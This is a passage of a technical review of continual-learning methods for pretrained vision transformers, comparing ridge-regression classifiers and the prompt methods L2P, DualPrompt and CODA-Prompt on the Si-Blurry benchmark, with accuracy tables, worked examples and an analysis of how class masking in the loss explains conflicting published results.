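| Frozen | 57.35% ± 8.23 | 77.65% ± 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned, features not stored | 69.91% ± 3.88 | 79.92% ± 0.07 |
| Fine-tuned while collecting features | 77.88% ± 4.28 | 86.52% ± 1.15 |

The standard deviations are consistent with order invariance. Each run uses a different random stream, so the classes become available at different times and anytime accuracy varies by several points. By the end, the frozen version has summed the same images in every run, so its final results are almost identical. The last version's final results vary more because its features depend on which images came first.

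The tiny spread of the middle version is harder to explain, because fine-tuning on a random first task should produce different features in each run. If the classifier also had no features from that task, it could not recognise the disjoint classes that appeared only there, and the number of those classes changes from run to run. Yan and colleagues also report two final accuracies for this version on ImageNet-R, 47.33% ± 0.12 and 50.75% ± 2.15. The same name may cover two set-ups, one with fixed features, so the 79.92% is weak evidence about the value of fine-tuning.

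The frozen version's 77.65% is surprisingly low. McDonnell and colleagues reached 89.0% offline with the same kind of classifier and a frozen ViT-Base. The order of the stream cannot explain the gap, but different pretrained weights, image processing or values of λ might. The 77.65% figure probably understates what frozen features can achieve on this benchmark.

Collecting features during fine-tuning gave the best result, even though it leaves some of the statistics out of date. The benefit of better features evidently outweighed the harm from mixing old and new ones, at least when fine-tuning stopped after one task. On CIFAR-100, this approach's final accuracy is only 0.24 points below that of FlyPrompt, which uses the same kind of regression to choose prompts. The gaps on ImageNet-R and CUB-200 are also small, at 0.6 and 1.1 points. FlyPrompt has a larger lead in anytime accuracy on CIFAR-100,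 at 5.4 points.

Anytime accuracy is low partly because Si-Blurry introduces many classes early, often with only a few images each. Ridge regression handles such classes badly because it adds up each class's features without dividing by the number of images, and λ shrinks the scores of rare classes the most.

A simplified case shows the size of this effect. Suppose all horse pictures have the same projected feature vector and all truck pictures have another. Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8. With λ = 10, after 500 horses and 10 trucks, a truck picture scores 0.57 for horse and 0.27 for truck, so the classifier calls it a horse. After 500 of each, the same picture scores 0.04 for horse and 0.95 for truck. The earlier error occurred because the classifier had seen too few trucks, not because it had forgotten them.

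*GACL*'s tests with different shares of disjoint classes support this explanation. The table gives anytime and final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Disjoint classes | GACL | Streaming discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.96 / 69.94 | 55.51 / 67.45 |
| 50% | 57.99 / 70.31 | 53.00 / 61.79 |
| 100% | 70.72 / 69.97 | 65.46 / 63.56 |

As the rare early classes disappear, GACL's anytime accuracy rises by almost 21 points, while its final accuracy barely changes. Some of the rise comes from having fewer classes to tell apart early on. Final accuracy also stays within half a point of 70% when the blurry sample ratio varies from 10% to 50%.

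Discriminant analysis has higher anytime accuracy than GACL when all classes are blurry, although *GACL* states that its method consistently outperforms the alternatives. This would make sense if rare classes are the problem, because discriminant analysis uses class means, which do not shrink when a class has few images. However, its final accuracy varies by almost six points between the three settings. Exact updates of the means and covariance would not depend on the order of the data, so the version tested may use approximate updates.

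Choosing a smaller λ does not solve the problem. Raising λ from 100 to 10,000 reduced GACL's anytime accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 51.01%, but lowering it to 10 made almost no difference. Setting λ to zero reduced final accuracy to 8.65%. Early in the stream there are fewer images than projected features, so the Gram matrix has no inverse unless λ is positive.

The update schedule could lower anytime accuracy further. The original RanPAC calculates its output weights only at the end of each task. A version that kept this schedule would have no weights for a new class until the first task containing that class ended, even if hundreds of images of the class had already arrived.

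### Storage and deletion

A method that keeps no images can still use a lot of memory. With M = 10,000, the Gram matrix has 100 million entries and takes 400 megabytes at four bytes each, more than ViT-Base itself. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of the entries would be enough. GACL projects to 5,000 features, so its matrix takes a quarter of the space. Once training ends, the model needs only the output weights and the random projection.

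*GACL* argues that its stored matrix R protects privacy because no one can reconstruct the individual feature vectors from it. This protection is weaker for rare classes. Anyone with both R and the output weights can calculate the sum of each class's projected feature vectors, and for a class with one image, that sum is the image's own projected vector.

The running sums have one advantage over a replay buffer when someone withdraws permission to use an image. If the features are fixed, subtracting hhᵀ from the Gram matrix and h from the class sum, where h is the image's feature vector, removes the image's influence completely. This requires having the image or its features again.

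### Adapting features without losing the prototypes

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models*, argue that features tuned on the first task fit later tasks less well as the tasks become more diverse. For each task, their method, PROTEUS, trains and then freezes a separate adapter, which is a small set of changes to the backbone's weights. It stores the mean and covariance of clusters of features that the adapter produces on that task. Because the adapter is frozen, these statistics still describe its features after other adapters are trained. At test time, PROTEUS runs an image through every adapter, picks the one whose stored statistics best fit the resulting features, and classifies the image by class prototypes.

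On six benchmarks with disjoint tasks, PROTEUS scored up to 14.19 points higher than the strongest competing method. But each test batch contained images from a single task, and PROTEUS chose the adapter by a vote across the batch. Si-Blurry does not provide such batches. Le and colleagues expect the choice of adapter to work for recurring classes too, since the stored statistics do not use class labels. On a blurred stream, though, several adapters would each train on only some of a class's images.

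HiDe-Prompt combines prompts with stored class statistics. It records the distribution of each class's features under the frozen backbone, then samples artificial features from these distributions to retrain the part of the model that identifies the task. This replays old classes without their images, and the statistics stay valid because the prompts do not affect them.

Yan and colleagues ran HiDe-Prompt on Si-Blurry CIFAR-100, collecting the statistics during the single pass, and reported 77.10% anytime and 81.77% final accuracy. These figures overstate its accuracy. Because a blurry class belongs to several tasks, Yan and colleagues tried the prompts of every task linked to the class HiDe-Prompt predicted, and counted the answer as correct if any of those prompts led to the right label.

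## How do L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt work?

L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt all train prompts and an output layer while keeping a pretrained vision transformer frozen. They differ in where they insert the prompts into the transformer, how they determine the prompts for each image, and what task information they need during training.

### Two ways to insert a prompt

Learned prompts came from work on language models. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, froze a language model and learned a short sequence of vectors for each task, which the model could attend to as if they were extra words. Training only these vectors, 0.1% of the parameters, worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model when there was plenty of data, and better when there was little.

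The simplest way to do this with images is prompt tuning, which puts the learned vectors in front of the image's tokens. Adding 25 prompt vectors to an image's 197 tokens gives a sequence of 222. Like any other token, each prompt vector then has its own query, key and value in every layer, and its content changes from layer to layer.

Prefix tuning adds vectors only to the keys and values of a layer. It splits the prompt into two halves, p_K and p_V, and changes the attention formula to

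Attention = softmax(Q[p_K; K]ᵀ / √D) [p_V; V],

where the semicolon means that the rows of one matrix go on top of the other. Park and colleagues write it this way. The original DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt formulas add the two halves one step earlier, so the layer's frozen key and value maps also act on the prompt. The prompt has no queries, so the layer puts out as many tokens as it took in, and every further layer needs a prompt of its own.

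The effect on a single token is easy to work out. If a is the total attention weight that falls on the prefix, then

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × (weighted average of the prompt's values).

Suppose a token's scores against three others are 2, 1 and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a prefix key with a score of 1 gives the prefix a weight of 0.20 and reduces the other three to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, in the same proportions as before. So within one attention calculation, a prefix can't shift a token's attention from the background grass to the horse's head. It can only blend in a learned vector, in an amount that depends on the token. Attention can shift in the next layer because its input tokens have changed.

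Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested both prefix tuning and prompt tuning in *DualPrompt*. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 86.51% with prefix tuning and 83.81% with prompt tuning. On ImageNet-R, it was 68.13% and 64.99%, respectively.

### L2P: a shared pool

The same group had introduced L2P a few months earlier in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). L2P keeps a pool of M prompts, each with a learned key. In the paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, the pool has ten prompts of five vectors each, and every image uses five of the ten.

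1. Pass the image through the frozen backbone without any prompt, and take the resulting feature vector as the query q.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between q and every key, and choose the N prompts with the highest values.
3. Put the chosen prompts in front of the image's tokens and pass the longer sequence through the backbone.
4. Average the final states of the prompt vectors and feed the average to the output layer.
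5. Update the output layer, the chosen prompts and the chosen keys.

The backbone therefore runs twice per image. The loss is

L = ℓ(prediction, y) + λ Σ (1 − cos(q, k_i)),

where ℓ is cross-entropy, the sum runs over the chosen keys, and λ is 0.5. The second term pulls each chosen key towards the query.

Here is one horse picture going through an invented pool of five prompts, of which the program chooses two.

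| Prompt | Similarity of its key to the query | Chosen? | Similarity after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | no | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.62 | yes | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.18 | no | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.55 | yes | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.40 |

With five vectors per prompt, prompts 2 and 4 add ten vectors to the image's 197 tokens. If the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.51. The two keys are at distances of 0.38 and 0.45, which sum to 0.83. Weighted by 0.5, they add 0.42 to the loss, for a total of 0.93. The cross-entropy trains the output layer and the contents of prompts 2 and 4, and the distance term moves their keys. The update does not test whether prompt 5 would have classified the horse better.

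The distance term pulls each key towards the average direction of the images it is selected for, but nothing pushes the keys apart, and a key that starts far from every image may never move. Wang and colleagues offer an optional remedy, which multiplies each distance by the prompt's share of all selections in earlier tasks. If the five prompts above had shares of 15%, 40%, 5%, 30% and 10%, the products would be 0.10, 0.15, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.06. L2P would then select prompts 3 and 5, although prompt 3 is the worst match in the pool. At test time L2P uses plain distances again, so the remedy works only if training has pulled the rarely used keys close enough to be selected.

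The remedy raised accuracy from 62.26% to 81.14% on 5-datasets, a benchmark that presents five small image collections one after another, including digits, letters and clothing. It counts the shares up to the end of the previous task, so this version of L2P needs to know when tasks change. L2P did not use the remedy on CIFAR-100.

The basic version of L2P needs no task numbers, and Wang and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-100 stream that has none. The frequency of each class rises and then falls along a bell curve, and the model trains on every batch once. L2P reached 88.34%, compared with 83.83% on ten disjoint tasks with five passes over each. It also beat DER++, which reached 85.24% with 5,000 stored images. Wang and colleagues believe that the smoother transitions helped. Blurring can't help in every case, since L2P later finished at 41.63% on Si-Blurry, where the mix of classes still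 changes abruptly.

L2P's selection rule still works as designed when tasks overlap. Its weakness is that different classes can share prompts. If a truck picture is closest to keys 4 and 5, it trains prompt 4, which changes the features of the next horse picture that also uses it. This already happens with disjoint tasks. Wang and colleagues counted which prompts each CIFAR-100 task used and found that the tasks largely shared the whole pool.

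A bigger pool doesn't seem to help on this dataset either. For the later comparison with DualPrompt, Wang and colleagues gave L2P 30 prompts of 20 vectors each. This increased the parameters from 46,000 to about 484,000, and accuracy went from 83.83% to 83.86%.

### DualPrompt: one prompt for all tasks and one for each

DualPrompt separates what all tasks have in common from what is particular to one. A general prompt of five vectors enters each of the first two layers for every image. An expert prompt of 20 vectors enters each of layers 3 to 5, and every task has its own expert prompt and its own key. With ten tasks this comes to about 476,000 parameters, or 0.55% of the transformer. (Prefix tuning is supposed to split each prompt into equal halves, which is impossible with five vectors, so the paper's description of the general prompt must be slightly off.)

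Wang and colleagues found these positions by trial on held-out ImageNet-R images. Accuracy was about the same with expert prompts in all twelve layers (67.09%) as in three (67.12%). The general prompt was more sensitive to placement, and spreading it over all twelve layers lowered accuracy from 68.46% to 63.13%. Wang and colleagues suggest that early layers hold knowledge that carries over between tasks, while somewhat later layers hold more task-specific knowledge.

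During training the program knows which task t an image comes from. It inserts the general prompt and expert prompt t, and minimises

L = ℓ(prediction, y) + λ (1 − cos(q, k_t)),

with λ = 1. The paper calls the second term cosine similarity and then minimises it, which would push each key away from its own images, so it must mean cosine distance. At test time the task is unknown, and the program uses the expert prompt whose key is closest to the query.

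The sum of cosine similarities between a key and its images' queries is highest when the key points in the direction of the average query, with all queries scaled to equal length. A DualPrompt key is therefore close to a prototype of its task. But a task in these benchmarks is a random group of classes, so an image can be more similar to another task's key than to its own. For example, suppose all queries lie on a circle. If task 1 contains horses at 0° and trucks at 90°, its key points to 45°. If task 2 contains zebras at 10° and cows at 30°, its key points to 20°. A horse image then has a similarity of 0.71 to its own task's key and 0.94 to task 2's key, so it gets the wrong expert prompt.

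*Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner* makes the same complaint about keys in general.

*Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) gives the example of a Persian cat whose features match the key for tabby cats. On ImageNet-R, DualPrompt chose the right task's prompt for only 55.8% of test images.

Unlike L2P, DualPrompt needs a task number for every training image. The program that generates the Si-Blurry stream can supply one, but it is less informative about the image's class. In the five-task stream sketched earlier, about 3% of the images in the large first task belong to classes assigned mainly to other tasks. In the small second task the share is about 17%, and these images pull the second key towards 48 other classes. The second expert prompt is also trained on only about 2,900 images, once each, whereas each expert prompt in the original CIFAR-100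 experiment was trained on 5,000 images over five passes. On a stream with no task numbers, DualPrompt would have to fall back on L2P's rule of choosing the closest key and pulling it closer.

### CODA-Prompt: a weighted mixture

Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *CODA-Prompt*, objected that the classification loss never trains the keys in L2P and DualPrompt, because choosing a prompt is an all-or-nothing step that no gradient can pass through. Their method mixes prompts instead of choosing among them. It learns M components P_m and builds each image's prompt as

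p = Σ α_m P_m, with α_m = cos(q ⊙ A_m, K_m).

K_m is the component's key, and A_m is a learned attention vector. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so A_m sets how much each feature of the query counts in the comparison. For example, a query of (3, 4) and a key of (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. An attention vector of (1, 0.25) turns the query into (3, 1) and raises the similarity to 0.95. If a component helps with animal faces, its attention vector can give little or no weight to features that matter only for cars.

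The weights change smoothly with the keys and attention vectors, so the cross-entropy loss can train both along with the components. If giving a component more weight would make "horse" more probable for a picture of a horse, the gradient adjusts that component's key to increase its weight on such pictures. The standard version of CODA-Prompt has 100 components and inserts a prompt of eight vectors into each of the first five layers. Adding components doesn't make the prompt longer.

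CODA-Prompt protects old tasks by freezing the components they trained, along with those components' keys and attention vectors. With ten tasks, each task trains ten new components. Frozen components still contribute to the prompts of later images, so new tasks can reuse them. Each weight α_m depends only on its own component's key and attention vector, so adding components does not change the old weights, as it would with a softmax over the weights.

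Adding components can change the prompt for an old image even if the old components stay fixed. Suppose the model learns component P₁ with key (1, 0) on the first task and adds P₂ with key (0, 1) on the second, and the attention vectors have no effect. A horse picture from the first task has the query (0.8, 0.6). Its prompt is 0.8 P₁ after the first task and 0.8 P₁ + 0.6 P₂ after the second.

To keep such intrusions small, Smith and colleagues add a penalty,

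‖BBᵀ − I‖,

for the components, the keys and the attention vectors in turn, where the rows of B are the vectors concerned. It is zero when they all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Without stored horse pictures, the program can't check how a new key responds to horses. It can only steer the new key away from the old ones. The example shows the limit of this, since its two keys are at right angles and the horse still gives the new component a weight of 0.6.

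The penalty matters more than the other parts. On ImageNet-R in ten tasks, the full method reached 75.45% accuracy, which fell to 70.66% without the penalty, 74.60% without freezing and 74.52% without the attention vectors. Removing freezing lowered accuracy by less than a point, even though Smith and colleagues describe it as crucial, but it did raise the forgetting score from 1.64 to 2.29.

CODA-Prompt needs the task boundaries to lock one set of components and start the next, and the total number of tasks in advance to divide the components among them. If horses return in a later task, only the new components can learn from them, and the penalty pushes the new keys away from the old ones that already respond to horses. Kang and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that the method assumes orthogonality between tasks, which blurred boundaries rule out. The penalty applies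 to learned vectors, not to the images, and 100 keys can all be at right angles in 768 dimensions regardless of the stream. But the most valuable part of the method also depends most on tasks being different from one another, so its benefit could well shrink when they overlap.

### The classes left out of the loss

The L2P and DualPrompt papers describe their classification loss as ordinary cross-entropy. When Smith and colleagues rebuilt both methods, they found that the official code also replaces the logits of all classes from past tasks with minus infinity while the model trains on a new task. They note that neither paper discusses this step and call it crucial for performance. They kept it in their own versions of both methods and in CODA-Prompt.

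Since exp(−∞) = 0, a masked class gets zero probability and therefore zero gradient. In the earlier truck example, masking "horse" gives probabilities of 0.73 for truck and 0.27 for tractor, and the horse logit does not change.

Other people's code does the same. A version of L2P on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, masks every class outside the current task, and a version of CODA-Prompt there masks the classes of earlier tasks. According to the documentation for *L2P* in CapyMOA, a software library for learning from data streams, the method relies on knowledge of the tasks during training, although the 2021 paper presents L2P as needing no such knowledge.

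Smith and colleagues measured how the mask affects plain fine-tuning of the whole network, without prompts or stored images. The table compares its final accuracy with that of two masked prompt methods. DomainNet contains photographs, drawings and other kinds of picture.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with mask | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 9.92% | 49.91% | 83.05% | 86.25% |
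| ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | 18.74% | 60.42% | 73.05% | 76.51% |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 10.12% | 48.93% | 71.32% | 75.45% |
| ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | 4.75% | 35.98% | 67.87% | 72.37% |
| DomainNet, 5 tasks | 18.00% | 39.28% | 70.73% | 73.24% |

On CIFAR-100, the mask alone adds 40 points, and freezing the backbone and using DualPrompt's prompts adds another 33. The order of these steps may affect how much of the gain is attributed to each, and Smith and colleagues give no figure for a prompt method without the mask. Still, someone who read only the first two papers would have attributed the whole gain to prompts.

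The mask keeps "horse" out of the loss for a truck picture, so the output layer is never directly trained to tell trucks from horses and has to rely on the backbone's features to keep them apart. Some forgetting also remained when Wang and colleagues gave DualPrompt the correct expert prompt for every test image. Its forgetting score on ImageNet-R was 3.95 points, which they attribute to bias in the output layer.

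This kind of mask fails on a blurred stream. If a horse picture appears after the horses' home task has ended, the code sets the logit of the correct class to minus infinity, and the loss becomes infinite. Masking every class outside the current task avoids the infinite loss but protects much less. In the second task of the sketched stream, the 50 blurry classes and three new disjoint ones all count as current, so only the 14 disjoint classes of the first task are protected. A blurry class with ten images in the task is exposed to all the other current classes. Running these methods on Si-Blurry therefore requires dropping the mask or replacing it, for example with the batch mask.

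### Results with clear boundaries

Each paper reported the best results at the time among methods that store no images. The table gives final accuracy on ten disjoint tasks and, in brackets, the accuracy from training on all the data together.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| L2P (2021) | 83.83% (90.85%) | – |
| DualPrompt (2022) | 86.51% (90.85%) | 68.13% (79.13%) |
| CODA-Prompt (2022) | 86.25% (89.30%) | 75.45% (77.13%) |

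These were offline experiments. For each CIFAR-100 task, L2P and DualPrompt used five passes over the data and CODA-Prompt used 20. For each ImageNet-R task, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt both used 50. CODA-Prompt's CIFAR-100 score is slightly below the one in the DualPrompt paper, but when Smith and colleagues ran both methods under equal conditions, DualPrompt reached only 83.05%, 3.2 points below CODA-Prompt.

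Much of DualPrompt's lead over L2P came from the way it inserts prompts. With prompt tuning instead of prefix tuning, DualPrompt scored 83.81% on CIFAR-100, about the same as L2P's 83.86% in the same paper, so prefix tuning accounts for the entire difference there. On ImageNet-R it accounts for about half of a 6.6-point lead. Smith and colleagues gave L2P prefix tuning in the same five layers as DualPrompt, and it scored 84.30% on CIFAR-100 and 71.66% on ImageNet-R, at least as good as DualPrompt, though with many more parameters. DualPrompt's division into general and expert prompts seems to have contributed little.

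CODA-Prompt outperforms DualPrompt partly because it trains about eight times as many prompt parameters. A version cut down to DualPrompt's size scored 73.93% on ImageNet-R, so 2.6 points of the full version's 4.1-point lead come from the design and 1.5 from the extra parameters.

Learning without Forgetting, an older method, sometimes outperformed the prompt methods. It fine-tunes the whole network and penalises changes in its old outputs. On DomainNet it reached 74.78%, ahead of CODA-Prompt's 73.24%. On ImageNet-R it beat DualPrompt with five tasks (74.56% to 73.05%) but fell far behind with 20 tasks (54.05% to 67.87%).

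The L2P and DualPrompt papers both list plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with a final accuracy of 33.61% and a forgetting score of 86.87 points, but these figures can't both be right. If accuracy on the nine old tasks fell by 86.87 points on average, it ended at 13.13% at most, and even a perfect score on the tenth task would bring the overall average to only 21.8%. The 9.92% accuracy that Smith and colleagues list in the CODA-Prompt paper is more believable. However, they list only 29.21 points of forgetting for this baseline, far too few for a network that has lost nearly everything but its last task, so they must have calculated forgetting in another way. Comparing forgetting scores between the papers is therefore risky.

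In 2025, Kang and colleagues still described prompt methods as the state of the art on benchmarks with clear boundaries. In *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report new best results on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and CUB-200 with their method, ProbPrompt. They found that the prompts L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt produce for different images become very similar, and that adding more components does not fix this.

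ProbPrompt replaces each fixed component with a normal distribution, with a learned mean and variance for every entry. For each image, it compares the query with these distributions and combines them into one, giving more weight to the closer ones. It then draws several random prompts from the combined distribution and averages them, giving more weight to those that resemble the query. A penalty keeps each distribution close to what it was one training step earlier. Unlike CODA-Prompt's freezing, this penalty needs no task boundary, so it could in principle work on a blurred stream, but the experiments use disjoint tasks.

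The paper names only L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt and one other prompt method as rivals, so its results mainly show progress among prompt methods. Other kinds of method have done at least as well on the same datasets. RanPAC scored above CODA-Prompt on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R in 2023, although with a different training set-up, and PROTEUS did well on disjoint tasks in 2026 with adapters instead of prompts. Prompts remain competitive when task boundaries are clear, but they no longer have an obvious lead.

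## How much do the three prompt methods forget on Si-Blurry?

The published results differ. Moon and colleagues reported in 2023 that L2P had a final accuracy of 41.63% on CIFAR-100, while Yan and colleagues reported 79.11% in 2026. Both groups used the default Si-Blurry settings, five tasks, a frozen ViT and no stored images. The table gives anytime and final accuracy from the two papers.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
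|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P, 2023 | 57.08 / 41.63 | 52.09 / 35.05 | 29.65 / 19.55 | – |
| L2P, 2026 | 76.23 / 79.11 | – | 44.40 / 42.03 | 64.30 / 61.42 |
| DualPrompt, 2023 | 67.07 / 56.82 | 66.09 / 48.72 | 40.11 / 29.24 | – |
| DualPrompt, 2026 | 76.04 / 76.62 | – | 46.13 / 40.80 | 65.03 / 62.43 |
| CODA-Prompt, 2026 | 79.13 / 80.91 | – | 51.87 / 48.09 | 66.01 / 62.90 |

Judging by the 2023 figures, these methods seem to perform very poorly on a blurred stream. In the 2026 figures, all three score only about 5 to 10 points below the CIFAR-100 results in their original papers, which came from disjoint tasks and several passes over the data. The ranking also changes, with DualPrompt's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 going from 15 points above L2P's in 2023 to 2.5 points below it in 2026.

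In their main results, Kang and colleagues repeat the 2023 figures for L2P and DualPrompt rather than providing a third measurement. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch mask | none mentioned for L2P or DualPrompt | yes |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Updates per batch | not stated | 3 |
| Learning rate | from each method's original paper | 0.005 |
| Prompts | original settings | five vectors in each of the first five layers |
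| Backbone | a pretrained ViT | ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k |

The 2026 entry for prompts may not hold for every method. DualPrompt probably kept its original prompt lengths, since Yan and colleagues list 0.55 million trainable parameters for it. Its original prompts and keys for ten tasks take about 476,000 parameters, and an output layer for 100 classes adds about 77,000, which matches that total. With five-vector prompts throughout, the total would be only about 0.21 million. CODA-Prompt has 0.92 million trainable parameters, compared with about 3.8 million in its standard version.

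The backbones may also differ. Kang and colleagues reuse Moon and colleagues' implementation but say their backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes instead of 21,000.

### What the batch mask does to an update

Yan and colleagues write the loss with the batch mask as

L = cross-entropy(z + m, y),

where z holds the logits, y is the correct class, and m_c is 0 if class c appears in the batch and −∞ if it does not.

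The truck picture from the earlier example has logits of 2 for horse, 1 for truck and 0 for tractor. Suppose its batch contains trucks and tractors but no horses.

| Class | Probability without / with mask | Gradient without / with mask | Logit after a step of size 1, without / with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.665 / 0 | +0.665 / 0 | 1.335 / 2.000 |
| Truck (correct) | 0.245 / 0.731 | −0.755 / −0.269 | 1.755 / 1.269 |
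| Tractor | 0.090 / 0.269 | +0.090 / +0.269 | −0.090 / −0.269 |

The mask protects the horse logit, but it also slows learning. On this picture, "truck" overtakes "horse" after one step without the mask, while "horse" still leads after one step with it. If the same masked update were repeated, "truck" would overtake "horse" only at the ninth step, as a by-product of moving away from "tractor".

Kang and colleagues credit the mask's success to the frozen backbone's stable features and say such a mask is less effective when the whole network is trained from scratch.

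The mask's protection also depends on batch size. In the first task of the five-task stream described earlier, a batch of 32 contains about 19 different classes on average, and a batch of 64 contains about 26. With the larger batch, the model compares more classes with one another, but the mask protects fewer.

Kang and colleagues write their mask slightly differently, multiplying each absent class's logit by 0. Taken literally, this would keep the class in the softmax denominator, where it would contribute exp(0) = 1. Their code probably removes the class instead, which would explain why the mask fails on batches of one image.

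### How much the mask raises accuracy

Yan and colleagues tested four rules for leaving classes out of the loss, with everything else unchanged. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Classes left out of the loss | L2P | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.08% | 61.98% | 58.42% |
| A random half of the other classes seen so far | 54.67% | 59.66% | 57.05% |
| Classes not yet seen in the stream | 53.36% | 57.74% | 56.75% |
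| Classes absent from the batch | 79.11% | 76.62% | 80.91% |

The batch mask adds 23.0 points for L2P, 14.6 for DualPrompt and 22.5 for CODA-Prompt. It also helps on the other two datasets, by 15.9, 4.7 and 17.5 points on ImageNet-R and by 13.5, 11.7 and 13.4 points on CUB-200.

Leaving unseen classes out of the loss does not help, because the model has not learned anything about them that it could forget. Once horses have appeared, they stay in the loss for every later truck picture. Few classes also remain masked for long, since 64 of the 100 have appeared by the end of the first task in the sketched stream.

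Accuracy even falls by 2 to 4 points under this rule. This may be because ordinary training lowers the scores of unseen classes before they arrive, which makes them less likely to outscore older classes. Yan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The random mask is a useful control because it also reduces the number of competing classes. It leaves out "horse" on about half of the truck pictures. On the other half, fewer classes share the probability, so training tends to lower the score for "horse" by more, and no horse pictures arrive to raise it again. The benefit of the batch mask must therefore come from which classes it leaves out, not just from making each classification easier.

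The mask also changes which method has the highest final accuracy on all three datasets, from DualPrompt without it to CODA-Prompt with it. Comparing the designs without the mask would mostly measure how well they tolerate a badly trained output layer.

DualPrompt gains least from the mask. One hypothesis is that this is because it uses a separate expert prompt for each task. If a truck picture and a horse picture pass through different prompts, their features may be less similar, and training on the truck may do less damage to the horse's score.

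Kang and colleagues tested the batch mask on DualPrompt separately, with batches of 32. On CIFAR-100, the mask cut the forgetting score from 35.12 to 11.71 points and raised anytime accuracy from 67.07% to 74.84%. Yan and colleagues got close to the same accuracies, 66.68% without the mask and 76.04% with it. Training the prompts on ImageNet before the stream began, without the mask, reduced forgetting only to 30.01 points.

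Kang and colleagues also compared several masks on ImageNet-R. Anytime accuracy was 40.11% without a mask, 39.40% with a mask that excluded only unseen classes, and 39.88% with a learned mask of the kind MVP uses. The batch mask and the task-level mask did better, at 45.59% and 48.71%. With one image per batch, where the batch mask fails, the task-level mask still reached 44.19%.

The task-level mask works even though it protects little besides the disjoint classes of earlier tasks, so those classes seem to need protection most.

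### What the mask does not explain

Yan and colleagues' unmasked runs let us split the gap between the two papers into parts. The table shows final accuracy and differences in percentage points.

| | L2P, CIFAR-100 | DualPrompt, CIFAR-100 | L2P, ImageNet-R | DualPrompt, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 result | 41.63 | 56.82 | 19.55 | 29.24 |
| 2026 result without mask | 56.08 | 61.98 | 26.18 | 36.08 |
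| 2026 result with mask | 79.11 | 76.62 | 42.03 | 40.80 |
| Total gap | 37.48 | 19.80 | 22.48 | 11.56 |
| Gap due to the mask | 23.03 | 14.64 | 15.85 | 4.72 |
| Remaining gap | 14.45 | 5.16 | 6.63 | 6.84 |

On CIFAR-100, the mask accounts for about three fifths of the L2P gap and three quarters of the DualPrompt gap. On ImageNet-R, it accounts for most of the L2P gap but less than half of the DualPrompt gap.

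The remaining 5-point difference for DualPrompt on CIFAR-100 could be chance. Each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the two anytime accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. Chance may explain part of L2P's 14-point difference, but probably not all of it. L2P's 2023 result had a standard deviation of 12.73 points, which makes its average uncertain by about 6 points.

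MVP's results on CIFAR-100 were similar in both papers, which may help explain the results for the other two methods. Moon and colleagues reported 68.10% anytime and 62.59% final accuracy, and Yan and colleagues' unmasked run gave 68.18% and 63.96%. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 evidently made little difference to MVP. Both papers trained it with a learning rate of 0.005. For L2P and DualPrompt, however, Moon and colleagues used the original papers' settings, which were designed for offline training.

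The learning rate can have a large effect on scores on this benchmark. In *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients*, CODA-Prompt scored 12.08% on Si-Blurry CUB with a learning rate of 0.00005, 58.40% with 0.0005 and 44.42% with 0.005. This 46-point spread is wider than the disagreement over L2P. A method run with an unsuitable learning rate may seem to forget when it has instead learned too slowly or too erratically.

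L2P's results also differ between research groups that both use the mask. On ImageNet-R, Kang and colleagues' L2P run finished at 20.46%, close to the 2023 result. Adding both the mask and their pretrained prompts raised it to only 27.86%, whereas Yan and colleagues got 42.03% with the mask alone. The position of the prompts could explain the difference, since the original L2P inserts them only at the input and Yan and colleagues describe inserting them in five layers. Smith and colleagues had found that L2P did well offline with prompts in five layers. Neither Kang's group nor Yan's varies L2P's prompt position or learning rate separately, so the cause of the difference is still unknown.

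Kang and colleagues' results with 100 tasks are also hard to reconcile with the rest. They ran CIFAR-100 as a stream in which each task introduced one class, and DualPrompt finished at 79.1%, 22 points higher than with five tasks. MVP finished at 76.2%. In Yan and colleagues' runs, by contrast, MVP lost about 6 points as the number of tasks rose from 5 to 20. Kang and colleagues do not explain why scores were so high on an apparently harder stream.

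### How much forgetting remains with the mask

By the definitions given earlier, final accuracy plus the forgetting score equals the average best accuracy the model reached at any point. The table applies this to Yan and colleagues' masked runs.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 79.11 + 11.53 = 90.64 | 42.03 + 19.16 = 61.19 | 61.42 + 29.15 = 90.57 |
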